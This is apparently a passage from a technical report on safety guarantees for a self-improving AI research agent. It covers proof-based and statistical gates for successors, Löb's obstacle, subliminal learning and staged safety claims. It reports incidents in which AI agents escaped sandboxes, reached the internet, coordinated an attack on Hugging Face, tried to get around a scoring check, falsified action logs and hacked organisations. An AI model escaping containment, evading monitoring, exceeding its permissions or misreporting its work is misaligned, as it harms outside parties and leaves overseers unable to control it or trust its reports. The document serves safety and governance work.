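The 37% figure assumes that the steps are independent. As with task runs, dividing the tolerated risk by the number of steps gives a safe limit for each step whether or not they are independent. If the agent has ten successors a year and the developer can allot them 0.1% of risk, each approval can have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

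### Gödel machines

One way to get near-certainty is to let a system change itself only when it has a proof that the change is good. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that works like this. According to the short description in *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, the original software contains:

- axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever people know about the environment;
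- a utility function chosen by the user, such as the total reward the machine can expect;
- a proof searcher, which generates pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that rewriting the software with that program will increase utility.

The machine then makes the change. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber shows that each rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would not do better by continuing to search for another rewrite.

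A Gödel machine's proofs, like any others, hold only if their axioms are true, so the machine needs the same accurate world model as the rest of the guarantee. Its utility function would also have to penalize severe violations heavily. Otherwise the machine could prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though the rewrite makes a leak more likely.

In practice, the proofs are hard to find. Nobody can currently prove that retraining a large network will make it more useful, let alone that the retrained network will stay within its limits. Proofs are more realistic for a narrow class of changes, such as replacing a piece of code with a faster one that gives the same output for every input. The developer could let the research agent make those changes to its own tools without retesting everything.

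### Why an agent cannot simply trust a copy of itself

A proof about a rewrite may have to cover what the new program will later prove. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats. They found that the most straightforward way to cover the new program's later proofs fails.

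Suppose agent A acts only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster. A can prove that T will have a safety proof for whatever B does. To approve B, A must also infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out this step, because T can prove the sentence "if T proves C, then C" only if T already proves C.

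The proof goes as follows, where C is any claim at all:

1. With the self-reference method that Gödel used, a logician can write a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then C".
2. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves the sentence "T proves L". Combined with L, this gives C, so T proves C.
3. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves C".
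4. Now add what A needs, and suppose T proves "if T proves C, then C".
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give "if T proves L, then C". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By step 2, T proves C.

If A could take the step for every claim, it could prove anything, including that it is safe to publish all the developer's models. When C is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result about consistency. A can still approve B by proving in advance that each of B's possible actions is safe, but then B's greater speed is of little use.

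The simplest way around this Löbian obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation can then prove less than the one before, and the chain has to end after finitely many steps. This is a serious defect for a chain meant to continue forever. It would matter less for the research agent, because a guarantee that covers ten successors needs only ten levels, and people could choose a new starting system when they renew the guarantee.

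Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to get a chain without an end. In the first, each system may rely on the next as long as a certain condition holds for its number in the chain. The condition holds for every number, but no system in the chain can prove this for all numbers at once, which blocks the fatal argument. However, the first system in the chain then proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false. The second method adds an unspecified number *k* to the system and lets an agent rely on its successor as long as *k* is above zero, with *k* falling by one at each step. This is consistent for every finite *k*, but it is unclear what *k* would mean for a real agent.

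### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

Common decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. An agent that decides after seeing heads would rather keep its $10, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent using updateless decision theory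 avoids this because it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin fell.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but the agent makes only one decision, so the question of whether it can trust a later self doesn't arise.

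The other version chooses one action at a time and reasons about its later choices without knowing what they will be. Its theorem needs stronger assumptions, for example that a self-modification can change only one later response and that the agent does not underestimate how good its best later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their theorems sketches and say that such results are far from giving much practical advice.

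The theorems also don't rule out that an agent might modify itself when it is indifferent between doing so and staying the same. Tiling preserves bad properties as readily as good ones, so the developer would still have to show that the first agent is acceptable.

The research agent's developer can avoid the Löbian obstacle for now, because people and separate programs can approve the agent's successors. The obstacle matters more if the developer lets the agent approve them itself, perhaps because they have become too complicated for anyone else to judge.

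### Which agents would keep their goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found cases where it fails.

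In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Everything then depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges future events by the utility function it will have then. It gladly switches to a function that gives everything the top score.
- An ignorant agent overlooks the effect of a modification on its later choices. It sees no reason to avoid harmful changes and may make one by accident.
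- A realistic agent predicts how it would behave after the change and judges the result by its present utility function.

In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program makes the change because it will then have a perfect score whatever happens on the board. A realistic program expects that the change would make it stop trying to win, which is bad by its current utility function, so it leaves the function alone.

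Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes essentially no harmful modification, even if the agent can change anything about itself. This is stronger than showing that one good policy exists, since an agent with several optimal policies might choose a different one. The designer doesn't have to punish self-modification for the result to hold, so the agent remains free to make changes that only speed up its calculations.

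But the theorem is about ideal agents with an explicit utility function, and nobody knows whether a trained network evaluates its future realistically. The research agent might also change its goals by mistake, because it can't predict what a training run will do to them. Preserving goals is good only if the goals themselves are good, and an agent that evaluates its future realistically would also have a reason to protect a bad goal from its developer.

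### Why no automatic gate approves all and only improvements

A developer who can't rely on the agent's own judgement needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no fully automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

Their proof needs only a very simple kind of improvement. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The present program prints 0, so any program that prints 1 is an improvement. The gate may use any method, as long as it always reaches a decision. Now consider a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

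1. It runs the gate on its own code. (A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene shows that programs with access to their own code exist.)
2. If the gate accepts it, it prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1.

The candidate is constructed to be an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts it, the gate is unsound because it has approved something that isn't an improvement, and if the gate rejects it, the gate is incomplete because it has rejected a real improvement. The same construction works against every gate, so no gate is both sound and complete.

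Moser and colleagues extend the argument to any score that depends only on what a program does, provided at least two programs have scores that can be ranked. For the research agent, the candidate could be a model that leaks files only if the gate approves the model. For a fixed starting program, the result is close to Rice's theorem, a general limit on deciding what programs do. Moser and colleagues also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof.

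Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and whoever makes the proposals learns a little more about how the gate works from each decision to accept or reject. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment, though people also make mistakes.

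The theorem is less damaging to a safety guarantee than it sounds, because the guarantee needs a gate that is sound (it accepts only real improvements), not one that is complete (it accepts all of them). A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better gate accepts a candidate only if a reliable system has checked a proof that the candidate is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate, including the Gödel machine, must miss infinitely many real improvements. Missing them may hurt the developer, but it doesn't cause a model to leak.

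### Drift over many updates

The developer can recover completeness too by using a less ambitious score. If the gate tests a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited time, it can identify exactly which ones improve the result within that time. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because running the gate takes longer than the candidate's time limit.

Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can still make a system steadily worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes it fast at one task and wrong at another:

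| Updates so far | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly reports an improvement every time, while the number of tasks the program can solve falls from ten to five. This happens without anyone attempting deception. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

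In this example, the measured score is a lower bound on the true score, because a task solved within the limit is certainly solved. A short test can therefore show that a successor is useful. It can't show that the successor is safe, because a test that stops after an hour can miss a leak that takes a week, and the true number of violations may be higher than the measured one.

### Gates based on statistics

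When proofs are out of reach, a gate can use statistical evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a gate that limits the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. It works like this:

1. Anyone or anything may propose a candidate and try it out on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate and assigns it part of an overall error budget. With a budget of 5%, the *k*th test may get 5%/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third.
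3. It compares the candidate with the present system on newly drawn examples.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for its share of the budget.

The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of even one false acceptance is also at most 5%. This limit holds only if the examples are valid evidence about the score and the candidates can't alter the gate.

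Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small numerical problem, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When a change only had to pass a quick screening on eight examples, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. None did with the full gate, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that applied a fixed 5% limit to every test also made no false acceptances. In a short demonstration with an image classifier, the gate accepted one retrained network, which raised accuracy on held-out pictures from 65.4% to 77.4%, and rejected the next.

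As the shares shrink, the gate misses more improvements. In one calculation with at most 512 examples, its chance of detecting a modest improvement fell from 29% at the 5% level to less than 5% by the tenth test. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, reduce this problem with a gate called TRUST, which allows some mistakes but limits their expected share among the accepted updates. Each accepted update allows more tests. A language model directs more of the error budget to candidates it judges promising, and the limit holds even if those judgments are poor. TRUST also corrects for reusing validation examples, though its guarantee relies on the assumption that the correction is large enough.

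Gao and colleagues tried TRUST on three benchmarks (two of reading questions and one of programming) with two language models. The underlying models stayed fixed while the system revised its prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, performed much worse:

| Average over the six settings | Greedy gate | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
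| Accepted updates that were not improvements | 45.59% | 2.78% |
| Largest fall in the score during a run | 4.96 points | 0.05 points |

TRUST also had the highest average final gain, 24.84 percentage points. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted a total of only three updates across all runs. But TRUST's results were much better than its formal limit required. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by ten points or more.

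Both gates bound a benchmark score rather than alignment. An update that raises a programming score but makes the agent more willing to leak a model would count as an improvement. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't limit rare, catastrophic losses.

The developer could run the same kind of test on violations, but that test would need far more data. Checking the present agent against its limit on attempted violations already takes 60 million test runs with no attempted violations, and a successor just over the limit would still pass one time in twenty. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 takes about three times as many runs, so testing ten successors in a year would take nearly 2 billion runs, compared with the million real jobs the agent does in that year.

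Complexity can also weaken the evidence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a learner that fits curves to data and switches to a more complicated curve whenever that improves its results. Each change looks sensible, but without a limit the learner can eventually fit any pattern, including random noise, and its fit to past data no longer predicts how well it will do on new data. Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantees for learning hold under self-modification if and only if a fixed limit applies to the complexity of everything the system could turn itself into. They recommend accepting a modification only if it clearly improves results on separate data and keeps complexity under a cap.

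### Unsafe versions that stay in use

A gate also has to respond sensibly when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether someone has permission for an action. A typical edit saved time by storing the result of a permission check and reusing it until the local record changed. The edited programs passed all the tests. Zhang and colleagues then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission further up the chain without changing the local record, and the edited programs kept acting after permission was withdrawn. The original program was slower but still correct, because it checked every time.

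In one experiment with 48 edit histories, the selection procedure kept using scores from before the rule changed. It kept unsafe programs in 22 of the histories, although the archive contained a correct one each time. All 22 came from one of the two editing models, GPT-5.6 Sol. After Zhang and colleagues rescored the programs under the new rule, the procedure chose correct ones in all 48 histories, but three of the chosen programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

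Unsafe programs also survived under unchanged rules. When the current program and all the proposed replacements failed the tests, a common procedure was to reject the replacements and keep the current program. In a matched comparison, all the candidates failed in 14 cases. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of them, while going back to the original program restored it in all 14. The original program isn't always safe, though, because a change in the rules can make every earlier version fail. The system then has to stop until someone finds a version that passes.

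The main study separately tried two safeguards, fully testing the candidates and falling back to an earlier version that passed the current tests. With either one, editing still ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests. The programs were small and had clear rules, and the editing models never changed, so the percentages may not carry over to the research agent. But the lesson about old scores should apply, because a new tool or network connection on the cluster could also invalidate last month's approval.

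### Traits that pass through data

A successor can also acquire a trait without any visible change to its code. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything in the wrong format and trained a second model on the lists. This training raised how often the second model named owls as its favourite animal from about 12% of the time to more than 60%, although the lists contained nothing about animals.

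Misaligned behaviour also passed from the first model to the second, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second away from the first, whatever those outputs are about. The proof covers only one small step, so it doesn't show that every trait passes on or that good ones reliably do.

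The research agent could influence a successor this way, even unintentionally, without the influence showing in the change log. The agent could truthfully record that it had written a million training examples, and a reviewer could read all of them without finding anything wrong. The developer can reduce the risk by not using the agent's data to train models that share its starting weights, but then loses a cheap source of training data for those models.

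### The agent's clause on successors

The agent's guarantee can deal with successors like this:

A successor is any AI system whose weights, code, standing instructions or tools the agent has changed, including the agent itself, and any model trained on data that the agent wrote. Before a successor does a real job, the developer must establish every clause of this guarantee for it, using the current specification, world model and tests. Results for earlier versions do not count unless the developer proves that the change leaves every output the same. The agent may propose successors, but it cannot change the approval procedure or see the tests, and two people who did not work on the successor must also approve it. Whenever the specification, world model or tests change, the developer retests the version in use. If no version passes, the developer runs none. The developer may not use data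 that the agent wrote to train another model that shares the agent's starting weights. The developer approves at most ten successors a year. The million runs and the 1% cover the present version and its successors together. The chance that at least one approval is wrong is at most 0.1%, which counts towards the 0.5% allowed for all assumptions.

The developer can state the inheritance property formally once it has a specification and a world model. The hardest word to define is "successor". Inside the developer's cluster, records of who changed which files and which data went into each training run can settle most cases. But another company might train a model on a report the agent helped write, and the clause would technically cover that model even though the developer has no control over it. A drafter should probably limit the definition to systems the developer runs or releases, and list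 the rest as an omission.

Proofs can show that the property holds after changes that leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was, but a retrained network behaves differently, usually by design. For those successors, the developer has only tests and audits, and no existing gate comes close to supporting a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong approval for severe violations. Until one does, the developer can honour this clause only by approving very few successors, or by giving each of them so few permissions that a wrong approval could do little harm.

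## Covering training runs, internal use and later updates

The guarantee described so far starts with the agent's first real job. By then, the agent may already have run code on the developer's machines millions of times during reinforcement learning.

Buhl and colleagues count staff use as deployment. They also think a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning it. This fits the argument from the first critical attempt, which applies to the first time anyone runs a dangerous system, for whatever reason. So "before deployment" has to mean before each stage in which the agent gains new ways to affect something. Each time, the developer has to work out what the agent can reach, what has changed since the last claim, and what to show again.

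### Training

During training, the agent can affect its practice environment, the program that grades it and any service it shares with other jobs. Its weights keep changing, so the developer has no fixed agent to test. If 1,000 copies of the weights are saved during training, and each needs the same 60 million test runs as the finished agent, the developer would need 60 billion test runs and would still miss the versions between copies. The claim for this stage therefore has to define the system S as the whole training run, and most of the evidence has to be about the barriers around it.

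Those barriers have to work better than in ordinary use, because models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes. Suppose the run contains 10 million practice tasks and the agent attempts a severe violation in one out of 1,000. To keep the chance that any attempt succeeds during the run at 0.1%, the barriers can let through at most one attempt in 10 million. For the finished agent, it was enough to stop 99 attempts in 100, because the developer could assume that the agent rarely tries.

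During an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through.

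The assumption about monitoring held. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A guarantee therefore has to list detecting an escape and stopping it as separate assumptions.

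OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but someone still has to give the order. An agent sending out a one-terabyte model at a gigabyte per second would finish in about 17 minutes, roughly as long as it took someone to acknowledge the alert in September. For the worst violations, the barrier therefore has to work without waiting for a person.

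OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second pause in three months. The model that escaped will not resume training. OpenAI plans a fresh run instead, which seems sensible because training could already have reinforced whatever led to the escape.

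On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for future runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as something to build towards and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the main rules:

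- Someone writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- The senior leaders who review the argument, who include the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new finding could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the developer starts a plan to pause every affected run.

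These rules specify who can stop a run and when, but not how strong the argument has to be. A developer could therefore follow all of them without ever deciding what probability of failure to tolerate.

### Evaluation

By the time an agent is evaluated, its weights have stopped changing, but it may get tools and tasks it never had in training. Evaluators may also weaken its safeguards to find out the worst it can do. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

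METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks that tested their ability to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one of them set up the main message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

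Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. They believed it would check how they had reached their results, and they worked hard to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built.

The harm came from a test, so no decision about releasing a product could have prevented it. The incident also creates a problem for later stages, because a developer relies on test records when it decides whether to let staff use a model. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The changes were small, but a developer can't tell how many runs were clean if its logs are unreliable.

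METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The broad account is still well supported, because the investigators had the message board itself and about 1,300 transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) recounts that OpenAI's security staff noticed a message board weeks earlier and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted a shared service, other staff who didn't know about the board repaired it and restarted the evaluations. The agents then set up a new board. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

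Singh argues that a repair is not enough reason to restart. He wants a safety team to judge what the failure means for the whole evaluation. The team would have the power to refuse a restart and would record its reasons. This would have helped in July, when the repair addressed only a technical flaw, not the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier training runs, the stages it thought most dangerous, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Singh reports that OpenAI later found its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring wasn't running during these evaluations.

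### Use by staff, and release

Once staff use the agent, it can reach real code, real data and the next model, and its sessions may last for days. Tests from the previous stage apply only as far as they resembled this work. The developer has to show that every clause of the guarantee written so far holds before the agent starts its first real job.

OpenAI describes a model that took misaligned actions during internal use. Before redeploying it, the company added new safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a good way to test a fix, but it can't reveal failures that nobody noticed the first time.

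The new monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. That may work for minor alerts, but the research agent's user is often the person waiting for the result, so somebody else should decide after a serious alert.

Release lets outsiders choose the inputs and may multiply the number of runs. A developer can withdraw an agent it offers through its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't get them back or stop others from running the agent. Several clauses of the research agent's guarantee depend on the developer being able to stop the agent, so the guarantee can't cover published weights.

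OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Under its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also records why it accepts a model's remaining risks and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. This record is close to the list of assumptions A, and it gives the next reviewer something specific to check.

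### Changes to weights, instructions, tools and memory

An agent in use keeps changing even if nobody trains a successor. Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | What the developer must show again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The world model and proofs about outside barriers | The claim about motives and all tests of behaviour |
| Standing instructions | Records of how the network was trained | All tests of behaviour, because every job now starts with different text |
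| Tools or permissions | Records of how the network was trained | The world model, the barriers, and tests of every kind of job that could use the tool |
| Memory | Everything, if the tests included similar memories | Tests with the new kind of memory |

The effect of adding tools is easy to underestimate because the network stays the same. OpenAI's framework treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it may do in real use, partly because better supporting software could bring out more. Testing the research agent without a debugger may therefore provide little evidence of what it can do with one.

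The agent's memory changes after every job, so the developer can't renew the guarantee each time. The developer could instead treat the agent's notes as part of the input and start test jobs with notes from real use. But a note such as "skip the log when the cluster is busy" works much like a standing instruction, and under the previous clause an agent that changes its own instructions has created a successor. Clearing the notes regularly would limit how much the agent can change its instructions this way.

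### What Anthropic and Google do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies typically already scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Those evaluations were designed to measure a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's newer guidelines also cover whether the training run itself is safe.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full reassessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A February 2026 revision introduced public risk reports every three to six months. Regular reports catch gradual drift that no single update would reveal, but a new tool can make last month's report obsolete. A guarantee therefore needs both a timetable and a list of changes that trigger reassessment.

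In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. TechSpot reported that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, which is a strong reason to doubt the August statement.

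Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before release once a model reaches certain capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extended rule is meant for systems like the research agent, but it applies only after the developer has found that the model is capable enough. A developer that underestimates the model's capabilities could therefore also skip the review.

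### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the act leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies can verify the companies' claims.

The act defines deployment more narrowly than Buhl and colleagues do. A developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so an agent that only staff use is not deployed. Large developers nevertheless have duties for internal use:

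- They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- They must review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.
- They must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Many leaks that would breach the research agent's guarantee would cause less harm than that.

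A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and it sets its own criteria for what is substantial. Retraining an agent that is used only inside the company doesn't trigger this duty. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with SB 53. The framework covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might circumvent oversight.

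New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's act closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering every stage. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. They promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If further training or new tools undermine their reasons for that judgment, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. If they changed the model deliberately, they must do this before offering the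 new version. But the AI Act's duties depend largely on whether a model is on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

None of these rules sets a numerical limit like the research agent's 1% or requires outside approval before a training run. A developer could therefore comply with all of them and still need to write most of this part of the guarantee.

### Whether every stage needs a claim

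Covering every stage takes substantial computing and can delay research. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used for the monitored inference (running a model). It also writes that stronger security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. As of August 2026, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

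Failures also delay development. The September escape stopped work on all of OpenAI's most capable models and permanently ended one training run. The July incident was not isolated either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. We can't calculate a failure rate from this list because nobody knows how many runs it came from, but the incidents make it hard to treat early stages as harmless.

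A better objection is that early versions of an agent are too weak to do much. A newly initialised network can't plan a leak, so a long safety argument for its first week of training would be unnecessary. The developer can reasonably begin with a simple sandbox and require more once the agent passes a capability test. That test needs a wide safety margin, because it may underestimate the agent's abilities and they may grow before the next test. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model that has learned a great deal from text, so the agent may be capable of harm before it attempts its first practice task.

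Containment is the right main support for an early claim, because an agent's motives hardly matter during training if nothing can get out. But recent experience casts doubt on relying on containment alone. When OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own improved barriers, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these gaps in a test is much better than finding them in use, but it gives little reason to think that none are left. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

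Containment is also not enough because the developer eventually takes the trained agent out of the sandbox. If training has taught the agent to conceal violations, even a perfect sandbox protects people only until staff start using the agent outside it. From then on, the developer needs evidence about the agent rather than the sandbox. The developer has to collect some of that evidence during the training run, because records of what was rewarded are hard to reconstruct later.

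Outsiders can check some of it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This makes claims about training easier to check, provided the assessors can see the runs that went wrong.

### Change plans for medical AI

Medical regulators have already had to deal with AI systems that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application when a manufacturer significantly changes a device. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask for approval of planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

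1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version has to achieve, and how the manufacturer will introduce it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect each other.

For a program that marks possible tumours on scans, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from two new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a test set that the manufacturer has kept separate. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can introduce it without another application; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. Teaching the program to diagnose a different disease would change its intended use, so the plan couldn't cover that.

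The main advantage of writing a plan beforehand is that people agree on the test before anyone has a new version to defend. In July, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to restart while an evaluation was pending. Such a plan could have required them to explain the message board before restarting.

The method carries over to the research agent only in part. With 500 scans that contain tumours, a manufacturer can measure a 95% detection rate to within about two percentage points. The agent's limit is roughly one severe violation per 100 million runs, and no affordable test can measure a rate that low after each update. The tumour program also can't recognise the test or tamper with its score, whereas the agent might. Finally, the FDA is a separate body that can refuse a plan, while the agent's developer would have to give an outside panel that power.

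So the agent's plan should allow only changes whose effect the developer can limit by some means other than counting failures. The clause on successors already exempts from retesting any change that provably leaves every output the same. The plan could also allow the developer to remove a permission, since this leaves the agent with fewer ways to do harm. Removing a permission still needs a test, because a job that depended on it may become impossible, and the agents that looked for ways around their limits in July had impossible tasks.

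Permitted changes can also interact. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, and the developer is unlikely to test every pair. It should therefore compare each new version with the one the panel originally approved, as well as with last week's version.

### The agent's clause on stages and updates

The 1% a year covers real jobs, so the earlier stages need their own allowance. The clause can read:

The developer makes a separate claim before training, before evaluation and before the first real job. Each claim lists what the agent can reach, what has changed since the last claim and which evidence still applies. The chance of a severe violation is at most 0.1% during training and 0.1% during evaluation, in addition to the 1% for the year of use. During training and evaluation, the agent has no internet connection and cannot alter the logs. An alert about a possible severe violation automatically stops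 every copy of the agent, and the developer tests this shutdown every week. Work restarts only after the review panel has recorded what the failure suggests about the agent's behaviour and why it is unlikely to happen again. During use, the developer clears the agent's notes every week and starts test jobs with notes from real use. The developer may make only two kinds of change without a new approval: changes that provably leave every output the same, and the removal of a permission after testing the jobs that relied on it. Any other change to the agent's weights, instructions or tools creates a successor, which counts towards the limit of ten a year even if people made the change. The guarantee does not cover release outside the company.

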